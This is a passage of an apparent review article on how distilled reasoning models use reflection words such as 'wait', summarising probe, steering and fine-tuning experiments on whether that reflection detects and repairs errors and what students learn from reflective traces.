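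In their second analysis, they cut traces at successive points, asked the model for an answer at each point, and measured the probability of the correct one. This probability often jumped instead of climbing steadily. They then compared the uses of "wait" before the jump in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and in s1.1, which was trained on far fewer of R1's traces.

s1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many "wait"s before the jump, but less seemed to come of them. In the R1-Distill model, a "wait" was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points in the probability of the right answer within the next 384 tokens. In wrong traces, on the other hand, the R1-Distill model wrote more "wait"s than s1.1. A thousand traces were apparently enough to teach the word, but not to teach a student to place it as well.

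Hwang and colleagues present this as a correlation, but they don't report how often such rises follow other paragraph openings. The R1-Distill model is the stronger of the two and might show large rises more often after any word.

An exploratory suppression test is consistent with their interpretation. They blocked the words associated with wrong answers in each model and averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. The R1-Distill model fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, while s1.1 rose from 70.2% to 71.2%, about as much as one more correct AIME answer would add. The R1-Distill model's change was larger, but its blocked words included "In" and "If" as well as "Wait", so the loss can't be attributed to reflection markers alone.

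### Reading correctness from hidden states

To find out whether a student has registered an error, researchers can look at its hidden states. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state:

$$p(\text{error} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Researchers fit the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ on traces they know to be right or wrong, then test the probe on new ones. They usually report AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A high AUROC shows that the hidden states contain information about whether the trace is right, but not that the model uses it.

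Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* that probes could readily detect from reasoning models' hidden states whether an answer was correct. Using the probe to stop the reasoning early significantly reduced token use. The models had kept producing reflection phrases and rechecking correct answers even after their hidden states strongly indicated that the answers were right, which counts against the idea that these phrases simply express what the model has registered.

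For a distilled model, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give a figure. They trained a probe on 100 MATH-500 problems and tested it on 200 others. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B it reached an AUROC of 0.852 from the end of the trace, and 0.686 from the first step alone. (They describe this model as RL-trained, but it is distilled.)

On the same scale, the markers of the 7B Think model in the planted-error test would score about 0.72. This figure and the probe's come from different models and different tasks, since the probe evaluates a whole trace while the markers respond to a single planted error. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that a student registers more errors than it expresses in its phrases.

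A more basic problem with the 0.852 is that a probe could reach a high score by recognising hard questions, without detecting anything about the particular attempt. Yuan and colleagues checked this by generating five traces for each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, which is not a reasoning model, wrong attempts had clearly higher error scores, averaging 0.481 against 0.278 for right ones. The distilled model had only 14 problems with both right and wrong attempts. On these, the probe showed no detectable difference ($p = 0.447$), and wrong attempts scored slightly lower than right ones.

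Fourteen problems are too few to show that the signal is absent, but the evidence doesn't establish that this student registers its own errors rather than just the difficulty of a question. If it registers only difficulty, that would also explain why it writes "wait" more often in traces that fail.

### What sets off backtracking in a student

Probes only read hidden states. Steering, which Zhao and colleagues used to make a model rely on ignored checks, changes them:

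$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction that researchers suspect represents something, and $\alpha$ sets how far they shift the model's hidden states along it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found such a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it to the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B made that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not have this effect.

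The base model therefore already computed something that only the distilled model connects to backtracking. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation, probably one of several involved in backtracking. They also found that the words the direction makes more likely do not trivially explain its effect, so it seems to do more than make the model write "Wait".

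This fits the idea that imitation can teach a student when to backtrack, but it is less clear what the direction stands for. It could represent a contradiction, general uncertainty, or a point where a writer would naturally change the subject. One could test this by running Kou and colleagues' altered and clean texts through the student and checking whether the direction is more active after an error.

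Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the same student just before it writes "wait". They trained crosscoders on it and its base model. A crosscoder breaks down the hidden states of two models into one shared list of features, so researchers can compare what each model represents. They then identified a small set of features that raise or lower the probability of "wait".

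Troitskii and colleagues examined the texts that activated these features most and intervened on the features. They found that many features affect how the reasoning continues. Different features led the student to start again from the beginning, recall earlier knowledge, express uncertainty or double-check. This is a reason to expect false alarms even from a student that uses the word sensibly, because it can have good reason to interrupt a derivation, such as recalling a useful theorem, without having made a mistake.

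Both studies intervened on the model, so they show more than a correlation between hidden states and words. They make it hard to regard this student's reflection as a verbal tic disconnected from the rest of its processing. They don't show that the internal causes are usually errors, and all the evidence comes from one 8B student.

### Doubts and shifts in belief

A model can also shift toward a different answer without having made an identifiable error. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four multiple-choice answers a model would eventually give. The probes weight hidden states from the whole trace so far, because probes on a single token performed near chance. The researchers treat a change in the predicted answer or its probability during the trace as a shift in the model's belief.

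Boppana and colleagues mainly studied DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, neither of which is distilled. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the steps where these models backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization, which they call inflection points.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly recall-based questions, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end in 215 of 522 R1 traces. Inflections occurred in 2.0% of the steps in these traces, compared with 4.5% in the others. If the model were merely performing doubt, the two rates should not differ.

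The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* makes the stronger claim that inflections occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large belief shifts, but the paper's figures don't support it. If both groups of traces were equally long, about a quarter of the inflections would come from traces in which the probe's output stayed steady. In one such trace, about the meaning of "New World Order", R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in the same answer stayed above 90%.

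Harder questions could again explain part of the difference, since they make a model both less certain and more likely to reconsider. For a closer test, Boppana and colleagues checked whether inflections, such as reconsiderations, occurred within ten steps of a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer. In R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a change as elsewhere on MMLU-Redux, but not on the harder GPQA Diamond questions. In gpt-oss, inflections tended to come before the change instead. Other window sizes and thresholds altered the results substantially. So traces with more doubt tend to have less settled answers, but nobody has shown that an individual "wait" marks a specific shift inside the model.

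Boppana and colleagues also ran their probes on the R1-Distill Qwen models from 1.5B to 32B, but didn't count inflections. Early in the trace, the probes predicted these models' final answers less accurately than R1's. For the 7B, 14B and 32B models, probe accuracy stayed flat for much of the trace and rose late. On these questions, the distilled models seem to have had more left to compute when they began writing, so it is less likely that they produced their reasoning after the answer was already settled. Whether their expressions of doubt coincide with changes of belief is still untested.

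### A first guess as the trigger

Dang and colleagues offer a different explanation for the same behaviour, in which a model reflects when its reasoning departs from an early guess. In that case, the early guess may be wrong rather than the later reasoning.

The two accounts differ most clearly when the model's early guess is wrong. Suppose its early guess in the multiples problem is 52. If it then reasons correctly to 46, an error detector should not trigger a "wait", but the conflict with the guess would trigger one just as the model reaches the right answer. If it double-counts and arrives at 52, an error detector should respond, but the answer matches the guess, so there is no conflict to trigger a recheck.

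The model's first guess at the answer can't easily explain the planted-error results. Both versions of each text begin with the same question, so the model should start with the same guess, and it often can't tell from a slip in one intermediate step what the final answer will be. The extra markers after an error suggest that something in the model responds to the step itself. A first guess could still explain some of the false alarms, which occur without any planted error.

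The probe results support part of Dang and colleagues' account, because R1's answer was often strongly predictable before it wrote any reasoning. One example in *Reasoning Theater* fits the account particularly well. On a question about the output of a print statement in Python 3, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, eventually with 90% confidence. R1 then identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer. The reflection came as the reasoning moved away from an early guess, but it also corrected a mistake, so this case is consistent with both accounts. The weaker early signal in the R1-Distill models suggests that their reasoning may have had a weaker early guess to conflict with, at least on these questions.

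### From noticing an error to repairing it

Even a reliable internal error signal would improve accuracy only if the model could make good use of it. Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of using their error signal in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. These models lack distilled reasoning habits, so the results apply to distilled students only by analogy.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
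|---|---|---|
| Steering away from the error direction | 53% to between 47% and 56% | 60% to between 60% and 64% |
| Using the probe to choose among 12 attempts | 62% (majority vote: 75%) | 70% (majority vote: 75%) |
| Asking for a revision every time | 60% to 57% | 70% to 67% |
| Asking for a revision only when the answer is wrong | 60% to 61% | 70% to 71% |
| Blending in half of a hidden state from a correct attempt | 65% to 0% | 33% to 7% |

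They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, like a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. They consider the last row, where accuracy collapsed, their strongest evidence. But the blended states left the models unable to write coherently, so the collapse is weak evidence about whether they normally use the signal. In the same tests, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. Those percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, so the gain would be two problems.

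The fourth row is more informative because the researchers asked for a revision only when the answer was wrong, so the model didn't have to detect errors itself. The 3B model got 40 of every 100 answers wrong and fixed a net one of them, so it had trouble correcting errors even when they were pointed out.

These results don't conflict with Ward and colleagues' finding that an internal direction causes backtracking. Ward and colleagues measured whether the student changed course, while Yuan and colleagues measured whether the answer improved. A hidden state can reliably trigger a reflection that doesn't improve the answer. Yuan and colleagues also did not check whether steering made their models express more doubt. In the 3B model, hedging language appeared in at most 1% of traces, and average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. A distilled student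 has at least learned a routine for checking its work when in doubt, which these models mostly lack.

Better timing alone may not be enough either. Kou and colleagues tried a decoding method that blocked the marker after steps the model had generated with high confidence. They tested it on four models, and it did not meet their preregistered criteria for success.

Two earlier figures also show this gap. The 7B Think model wrote a marker after about 71% of planted errors, but in the students that Kang and colleagues trained, only about 4% to 6% of reflections that began from a wrong answer ended with the right one. The models and the errors differ, so these figures can't be combined into a rate of repair. A planted error like "99 ÷ 3 = 31" takes one line to correct once the model has noticed it, whereas a student that has taken the wrong approach to a competition problem still has to find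 a better one after noticing the error.

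## What does a student gain from training on reflective traces?

A student that rarely corrects its own mistakes may still have learned something from the reflections in its training data. Researchers have tested this by altering the traces, training a new student on each version and comparing the results.

### Training without the words

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of Alibaba's QwQ. They then trained the same model on altered copies of the traces. For one copy, they used GPT-4o-mini to find sentences with keywords such as "wait", "let me think again" and "but", and removed all of those sentences.

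The student trained on the original traces averaged 66.3% on four mathematics tests, compared with 63.0% for the student trained on traces without the keywords and 54.2% for the untrained model. (The paper reports 56.7% for the untrained model, but its four scores average 54.2%.) The keyword-free traces therefore produced 8.8 of the 12.1 points gained with the originals, or about 73%.

The 3.3-point drop may be noise. Removing only 20% of the keywords led to a lower average (62.3%) than removing all of them, while removing half led to 65.9%. But scores on the two large tests, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, were lowest when all the keywords were removed, by 2.6 and 4.1 points, so removing them may slightly reduce accuracy. It is also unclear from the description whether the researchers cut only the keywords or the whole sentences around them. If they cut the sentences, they also removed some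 of the checking, and the student still did well.

This test has an advantage over blocking "wait" in a finished model, because the student never learned to depend on the word. It shows that a student can gain most of the benefit of long traces without seeing the usual markers.

### Breaking up the argument

Li, Cao and colleagues also altered the order and coherence of the traces. They used a Llama model to split each trace into steps at backtracking, self-checks and other breaks. They then deleted some of the steps, replaced some with steps from other problems, or shuffled the steps. They left the written solution after each trace intact.

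| Training data | Average accuracy | Keywords per AIME 2024 response | Tokens per AIME 2024 response |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 54.2% | 0 | 825 |
| original traces | 66.3% | 143 | 13,088 |
| a third of steps deleted | 62.3% | 143 | 11,889 |
| two thirds deleted | 53.5% | 90 | 6,798 |
| all deleted, solution kept | 49.5% | 0 | 620 |
| two thirds replaced | 52.0% | 165 | 12,864 |
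| all replaced | 44.5% | 44 | 5,304 |
| two thirds shuffled | 57.2% | 201 | 16,221 |
| all shuffled | 56.1% | 210 | 18,054 |

The student trained on fully shuffled traces wrote about 47% more keywords on AIME problems than the student trained on the originals, and its average accuracy was 10 points lower. More than 92% of its responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively". The student trained on traces with replaced steps announced a different approach without having tried a first one, and wrote "Case 2" without a Case 1. Both students had learned to write phrases that signal a check, but not the reasoning that the check should examine.

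So writing the markers often and at length is not enough for good reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues go further and conclude from the deletions that students need examples of errors, dead ends and recovery. The deletions can't establish that, because they removed ordinary derivations along with the reflections and often left text that no longer made sense. Deleting every step avoids the second problem because it leaves a clean solution, and the student trained on those solutions did worse than the untrained model. But this deletion removed all the exploratory reasoning, not just the reflection.

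### A reflective style from an ordinary model

Hu and colleagues suggest that R1's reasoning style is itself likely to be more effective, and so worth copying. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tried to reproduce that style without R1. They prompted GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, to work through four stages (framing, exploration, verification and synthesis) and to begin each change of direction with a phrase such as "Wait", "Let me double-check", "What if" or "Now I see how".

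They trained three students on these synthetic traces and three on R1's. Each set had 18,242 questions and only correct answers. They also made one set of synthetic traces that ended in wrong answers and another of questions with answers but no traces. Each cell below gives accuracy on MATH-500, then on AIME 2024.

| Student | Untrained | R1's traces | Synthetic traces | Synthetic, wrong answer | Answers only |
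|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4 / 6.7 | 68.4 / 23.3 | 64.2 / 16.7 | 48.2 / 10.0 | 40.6 / 6.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 52.8 / 10.0 | 78.2 / 33.3 | 77.0 / 33.3 | 62.8 / 20.0 | 56.2 / 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8 / 16.7 | 89.0 / 53.3 | 83.4 / 46.7 | 80.2 / 26.7 | 78.8 / 20.0 |

On MATH-500, the synthetic traces gave the Llama student 87% of the improvement it got from R1's traces, the Ministral student 95% and the Qwen student 54%. The results were this close partly because Lippmann and Yang made the two training sets the same size. R1 had solved 25,802 of the questions, but they dropped those missing from GPT-4o's set. This removed thousands of examples from R1's set, probably including many of the harder ones.

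The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of style, because it has no comparison set of GPT-4o solutions to the same questions written without the prescribed phrases. Students might have learned nearly as much from those. The phrases are also of different kinds. In a separate collection of 16,710 R1 traces, Lippmann and Yang counted an average of 67.6 "integration" phrases (such as "Therefore") per trace, but only 1.4 phrases announcing a verification.

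The students' AIME 2024 results are harder to explain as copying, because both students outscored their teacher. GPT-4o, with the same prompt, solved 5 of the 30 problems, while the Qwen student trained on its traces solved 14 and the Ministral student 10. More likely, the traces taught the students to work at greater length (their responses became much longer) and so to make better use of what they already knew. Training only on GPT-4o's successful attempts may also have helped.

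### Traces that end in the wrong answer

The students trained on wrong answers still beat the untrained models on every test. In their training traces, GPT-4o-mini had supplied a false final answer in the right format, but the reasoning before it was unchanged. For example, the trace about multiples of 3 and 5 would still find the double counting and work out 52 − 6, but then give 48. Lippmann and Yang therefore do not claim that style alone improves reasoning.

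Li, Cao and colleagues instead trained a student on QwQ's own failed attempts, in which the wrong answer follows from the wrong reasoning. This student averaged 63.1%, only 3.2 points below the student trained on correct traces. On AIME 2024 it solved three fewer problems, whereas the Qwen student in *Style over Substance* solved six fewer when the answers no longer matched the reasoning. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the shuffling results. A trace that contradicts itself seems to be a worse training example than one that is consistently mistaken.

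Faulty arithmetic also did surprisingly little damage. The student trained by Li, Cao and colleagues still averaged 62.0% when 70% of the digits in its training traces were replaced at random, but fell to 2.7% when all of them were.

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports a similar gap in two much smaller students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. After fine-tuning on incorrect traces paired with correct answers, they answered well even though their own intermediate steps were poor. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong final answers can teach a student more than correct human-written traces. Its explanation is that the model-written text is closer to what the student would produce itself and often contains many sound steps despite the wrong answer. This may partly explain why traces from any capable model work well, with or without reflection.

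The most extreme result is a poor guide to distilled students because it comes from models trained from scratch. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained transformers on the step-by-step records of a formal solver. Models trained on records unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on the correct ones, and better on unfamiliar types of problem. But when Li, Cao and colleagues put unrelated steps into their traces, the student lost everything it had gained. Their student already knew a good deal of mathematics and could learn bad habits from incoherent text, whereas a model trained from scratch has no prior mathematical ability to lose.

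### From the first candidate answer to the sixth

None of these experiments varied only the amount of reflection in a trace. Kang and colleagues, who had found that reflections seldom change an answer, did so by cutting traces off at different points.

Kang and colleagues took mathematics problems with existing R1 traces and had Qwen3-8B write a second trace for each problem. They kept only traces that ended correctly and in which the right answer appeared more than six times as a candidate. They then made six versions of the data, cutting each trace at its first candidate answer in the cut-at-1 set, at its second in the cut-at-2 set, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written the trace then added a final answer, so that no training example broke off abruptly. They dropped the fewer than 0.5% of traces in which the final answer differed from the last candidate.

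Longer traces would normally mean more training text, so Kang and colleagues trimmed every set to 28 million tokens. The cut-at-6 set therefore has about half as many questions as the cut-at-1 set (3,405 versus 6,754), with about twice as much text on each (roughly 8,200 tokens versus 4,100). They describe the sets as containing one to six reflections per trace, but by their own definition of a reflection, the range is zero to five.

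They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set and tested them on the same five benchmarks as before. More reflection in the training data led to higher accuracy. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the cut-at-6 students beat the cut-at-1 students by 4.05 points on average. The gain has two parts:

$$\underbrace{4.05}_{\text{final answer}} = \underbrace{3.75}_{\text{first answer}} + \underbrace{0.30}_{\text{later reflection}}$$

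About 93% of the gain appeared in the students' first answers, before any reflection. The students learned to reflect more, writing an average of 5,636 extra tokens after their first answer. Over 1,000 attempts, that comes to 5.6 million extra tokens and three more correct answers from reflection. Results with R1 as the teacher were similar.

Training on reflective traces can improve a student even when its own reflections achieve very little, so higher accuracy after such training doesn't show that the student's checks work.

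The effect is probably real, though modest. In another experiment by Kang and colleagues, where the choice of data made no visible difference, each student's scores varied by 1.7 points between versions. A 4.05-point difference averaged over two students is well above that. But it is small compared with the total effect of distillation. The Llama student scored 7.9% before any training, and fine-tuning on traces from the same teacher raised its score to about 26% in that other experiment.

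### Why would confirming a right answer teach anything?

According to Kang and colleagues, every trace in all six sets solves its problem correctly. If so, the first candidate in each trace was already right, and the additional reflections mostly confirmed it. The students had almost no corrections to imitate, which may be why their own reflections helped so little. The lack of corrections does not explain why their first answers improved.

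Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections show the student several ways to solve the same problem, and that this variety helps it solve new problems. For example, a model that counts multiples with a formula and then checks the count by listing them has demonstrated two methods.

Repetition could produce the same gain without any variety in method. Many reflections restate the original argument in slightly different words, which gives the student several chances to learn the important steps. Telling these explanations apart would require training one student on reflections that repeat a single method and another on equally long reflections that use different methods, with the same problems in both sets.

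Another possibility is that the student learned to check its work before stating an answer. The method of Kang and colleagues would count any resulting corrections toward first-answer accuracy. Trace length gives some evidence against this, because the students used about as many tokens to reach their first answer whichever set they had trained on. They had therefore not simply added a round of checks, though they could have used the same number of tokens differently. Counting corrections of intermediate steps before the first answer would help settle this.

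Since the token budgets were equal, a more mundane explanation may also be that the extra problems in the cut-at-1 set taught the student little. In a separate experiment, Li, Cao and colleagues found that 16,000 R1 traces brought their 32B student to an average of 69.4%, only 3.1 points more than it had reached with 4,618 QwQ traces. The comparison is rough because the teachers differ. If the benefit of new problems falls that quickly, a second look at an old problem could teach the student only a little and still be the better use of 4,000 tokens.

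### Adding real corrections

Kang and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether students learn to correct themselves from examples of correction. They found about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace with at least one corrective reflection and a trace whose reflections only confirmed a right answer. They built five training sets from the same problems, using the corrective trace for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the problems. The repair rate in this table is the chance that a wrong candidate answer is followed by a right one.

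| Problems with a corrective trace | Llama repair rate | Llama accuracy | Qwen repair rate | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Neither accuracy nor the repair rate rose with the share of corrective traces, even though some students had seen thousands of successful corrections and others had seen none. The Qwen student trained entirely on corrective traces had the lowest repair rate of its group.

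The traces may have contained too little correction for the student to learn from. A trace needed only one correction to qualify, and that correction might take up a few dozen tokens out of thousands. The training loss gives those tokens no special weight. It also rewards the student for reproducing the wrong answer that came first, so a corrective trace trains the student to make the mistake as well as to fix it. The mistakes are also Qwen3-8B's, and a weaker student may make different ones. The experiment shows that ordinary imitation of corrective traces doesn't teach correction, but training might still teach it if the mistakes were left out of the loss or the traces used the student's own errors.

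### When RL follows distillation

RL seems to have improved the two models that Kang and colleagues tested mainly by improving their first answers, as better training data did, even though RL rewards a student for ending with the right answer. In the model that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, first answers improved by 4.6 points after RL, and reflection contributed another 0.3. In the other, a 7B model that its developers had also fine-tuned on traces before RL, first answers improved by 7.7 points and reflection added 0.1.

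RL can even remove reflective vocabulary. Kou and colleagues, who used counts to trace "wait" to training text, fine-tuned a model to write the word and then applied RL. The word disappeared, and accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Losing the word can't be credited for that rise, because models that had never used it typically gained at least as much in the zero-RL runs. But the result shows that a student can drop a copied marker and still improve substantially. However, a marker learned in a brief round of fine-tuning may be easier to lose than one learned from 800,000 samples.

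### Deleting reflections to shorten the traces

If reflective passages were especially useful for training, deleting them should hurt the student's performance more than deleting other text. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, while looking for ways to shorten traces. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long traces in which about 30% of the steps were reflective, identified by words such as "wait" and "hmm".

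Lyu and colleagues used two automatic methods to choose which steps to delete. One method tended to pick more reflective steps than the other. They then made each method delete reflective steps at the other's rate, while keeping the total number of deletions the same. The baselines in their summary table seem to come from a different experiment, in which they deleted single tokens rather than whole steps, so the comparison below uses their published results for whole steps.

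| Share of steps kept | Change in what was deleted | Mathematics | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | fewer reflective steps | 28.7% to 27.0% | 40.9% to 38.1% |
| 70% | fewer reflective steps | 23.7% to 25.4% | 40.6% to 35.9% |
| 50% | more reflective steps | 25.0% to 27.7% | 41.8% to 40.5% |
| 70% | more reflective steps | 23.6% to 23.3% | 38.6% to 38.8% |

In mathematics, students did not do consistently better or worse when the training data kept more reflective steps and fewer others. On general questions, they did somewhat worse. Lyu and colleagues conclude that long traces repeat the essential argument throughout, in both reflective and ordinary steps, so the student can learn it from whichever steps remain.

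This suggests that repetition, rather than any special value of reflection, explains the cut-at-n results, but the evidence is weak because the scores are noisy. With both methods, deleting half the steps led to higher mathematics scores than deleting 30%, which is unlikely to be a real benefit. Such noise could easily hide an effect of about four points, the size that Kang and colleagues found.

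### A teacher that changes course too often

Kang and colleagues added reflections only after a finished solution. Reflection in the middle of a solution may be worse for a student to learn from. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) had two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, solve the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems. They kept only correct traces and trained four students on each teacher's work.

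The students of gpt-oss did better in every case, leading by an average of 5.1 points across five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.8 for Qwen2.5-32B, 5.3 for Qwen3-8B and 21.0 for Llama3.1-8B. Longer training did not close the gap. Li, Xi and colleagues also tried tripling the token limit per answer for three of the four students, and that did not close it either. The Qwen students of the two teachers scored nearly the same on MATH-500, so the difference came from harder problems.

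Li, Xi and colleagues had another model label the purpose of each step in the traces. R1 often branched off into a new idea without pursuing it far, while gpt-oss tended to follow one line of deduction. The students learned these patterns, and those trained on R1's traces often got stuck in side branches that kept them from reaching a solution.

R1's traces were nevertheless easier to imitate. The students' average training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 per token on R1's text and about 0.6 on gpt-oss's. Most of the remaining loss fell on words that change the direction of the reasoning, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "probably" in R1's traces and "Check", "Thus", "Actually" and "Wait" in gpt-oss's. Training reduced the Qwen3-8B student's average loss on these words in R1's traces from 3.54 to 1.53, which corresponds to raising their probability from roughly 3% to 22%. The student had learned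 that R1 writes such words but still could not predict very well when they would appear.

The two teachers differ in many ways besides how often they change course, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of backtracking. Two follow-up experiments come closer. When Li, Xi and colleagues deleted random steps from both teachers' traces, gpt-oss's students got much worse, while R1's students hardly got worse and sometimes improved. When they removed the traces with the most branching from R1's set, its students gained 3.6 points on average over the five benchmarks, and up to 5.5 on one of them. Students therefore did better when trained on a smaller set with less backtracking, although the filter may also have changed the mix of problems.

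This result may be consistent with the cut-at-n experiments. A reflection after a finished solution usually goes over a complete, working argument, while an abandoned branch gives the student only the beginning of an argument and an example of giving up. If students learn mostly from the mathematics in a trace, extra confirmations should help them and unfinished branches should not, which is roughly what the two studies found. This explanation is speculative because no single experiment varied both kinds of reflection.

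A teacher that often changes course may lower the accuracy of weak students most. Llama3.1-8B scored 20.1% on AIME 2024 with R1 as its teacher and 53.8% with gpt-oss. The gap was much narrower for Qwen2.5-7B, at 52.1% and 64.5%, so model size alone can't explain it. The Qwen models may have started with enough mathematical skill to finish more of their lines of reasoning.

Training on shorter traces only partly shortens what a student writes. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, students trained on traces with half the steps missing still wrote 70% to 81% as many tokens on mathematics problems as students trained on the full traces. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) examines whether students use more tokens on the problems that need them, by comparing the length of a model's traces with the time people take on the same problems. The abstract reports a correlation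 of 0.64 for the teachers and says that this alignment collapsed in the distilled students, which copied the length of the traces but not the way it varied with difficulty. The loss can't be complete, since the student that Li, Cao and colleagues trained on the original traces used an average of 3,551 tokens on a MATH-500 problem and 13,088 on an AIME problem. Students seem to learn the broad difference between an easy test and a hard one more readily than they learn which individual problems need another look.

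## When does reflection help, and when does it only cost tokens?

A distilled model doesn't reflect on every question, and the first word of its trace can determine whether it does. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) started the traces of three distilled models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) with a fixed word such as "Okay", "Alright", "Let" or "To", and let the models generate the rest.

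Opening with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to long traces with many checks and changes of course. Nguyen and colleagues call this backtracking reasoning, a term that also covers self-verification. Linear reasoning goes straight to the answer. The opening alone changed accuracy by up to 20% and response length by a factor of up to 5.8 on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, and the backtracking openings did better.

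### A sum in base 7 and the capital of Greece

The same openings had opposite effects on two simpler kinds of question. One was "counterfactual" arithmetic, which means ordinary sums in an unusual number base. The students mostly answered these in the linear mode by default, and forcing "Okay" improved their performance by up to 60%. (It is unclear whether this means percentage points, and the individual scores appear only in charts.)

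One example asks for 66 + 50 in base 7, which is 146. By default, the 8B Llama student worked out that 6 + 5 makes one seven with 4 left over and wrote that the digit should be 4, but then answered 116. With "Okay", it converted both numbers to base 10 and added them, added them again directly in base 7, and confirmed that both methods gave 146. It then checked every digit again, which didn't change the answer.

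The other kind of question asked for the capital of a country. The students reflected at length on these questions by default, but did better with a linear opening such as "To". When asked for the capital of Greece, the 1.5B student answered "Athens" if its trace began with "The". If the trace began with "Okay", the student mentioned Athens early on, then considered Thessaloniki, described it as the capital of a nonexistent island, and ended with the wrong city.

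A likely reason for the difference is that the student can do the sum a second way, so a check can provide new evidence. When it checks the name of a capital, it can only write down more associations, and in a 1.5B model many of those are false.

These comparisons don't isolate backtracking, because the opening word also changes the method, the tone and the amount of text. In the base-7 example, the student may have needed only the second method, without the "Wait" that introduced it.

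### Why a student picks the wrong mode

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. DeepSeek's fine-tuning set mixes R1's traces with text from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that answers in a linear style. The data pairs each question with a style but doesn't include the reason for the pairing. Nguyen and colleagues call this a fork in the road, a point where several continuations are valid and the preceding text doesn't give enough information to choose between them. The student model still has to predict the next word, so it may learn to rely on incidental features that correlate with each style.

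Nguyen and colleagues conclude that distilled models choose a mode based on irrelevant wording rather than the structure of the problem. Their direct evidence about wording comes from much smaller models, fine-tuned on puzzles made of linked equations. The equations formed two chains from one starting value, and only one chain led to the variable in the question. Listing the same equations in a different order could make a model follow the other chain. When the researchers added a sentence to each training solution explaining the choice of chain, a 0.5B Qwen model reached 93% accuracy on single attempts and almost always found the answer within eight attempts.

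The reordering test was not run on the distilled models. Those models often defaulted to the worse mode for the question, and a single opening word was enough to change the mode. These results don't identify what determines the default. The arithmetic prompt, for instance, told the model to think step by step, which may have favored the linear style.

### Changes of course in the middle of a trace

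A model can also change course partway through its reasoning. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such shifts in more than a million traces. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with RL, and added DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o for comparison. None of these models is distilled.

A trace counts as containing a shift if it has a phrase such as "wait" or "recheck" and materially revises the earlier plan, for example by rejecting a hypothesis or switching methods. A check that leaves the plan unchanged does not count. GPT-4o judged the traces, and its agreement with the majority of human labelers was 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

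Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces. On MATH-500 they were rarer still, and the traces that contained them were less accurate:

| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (RL) | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (RL) | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B (RL) | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
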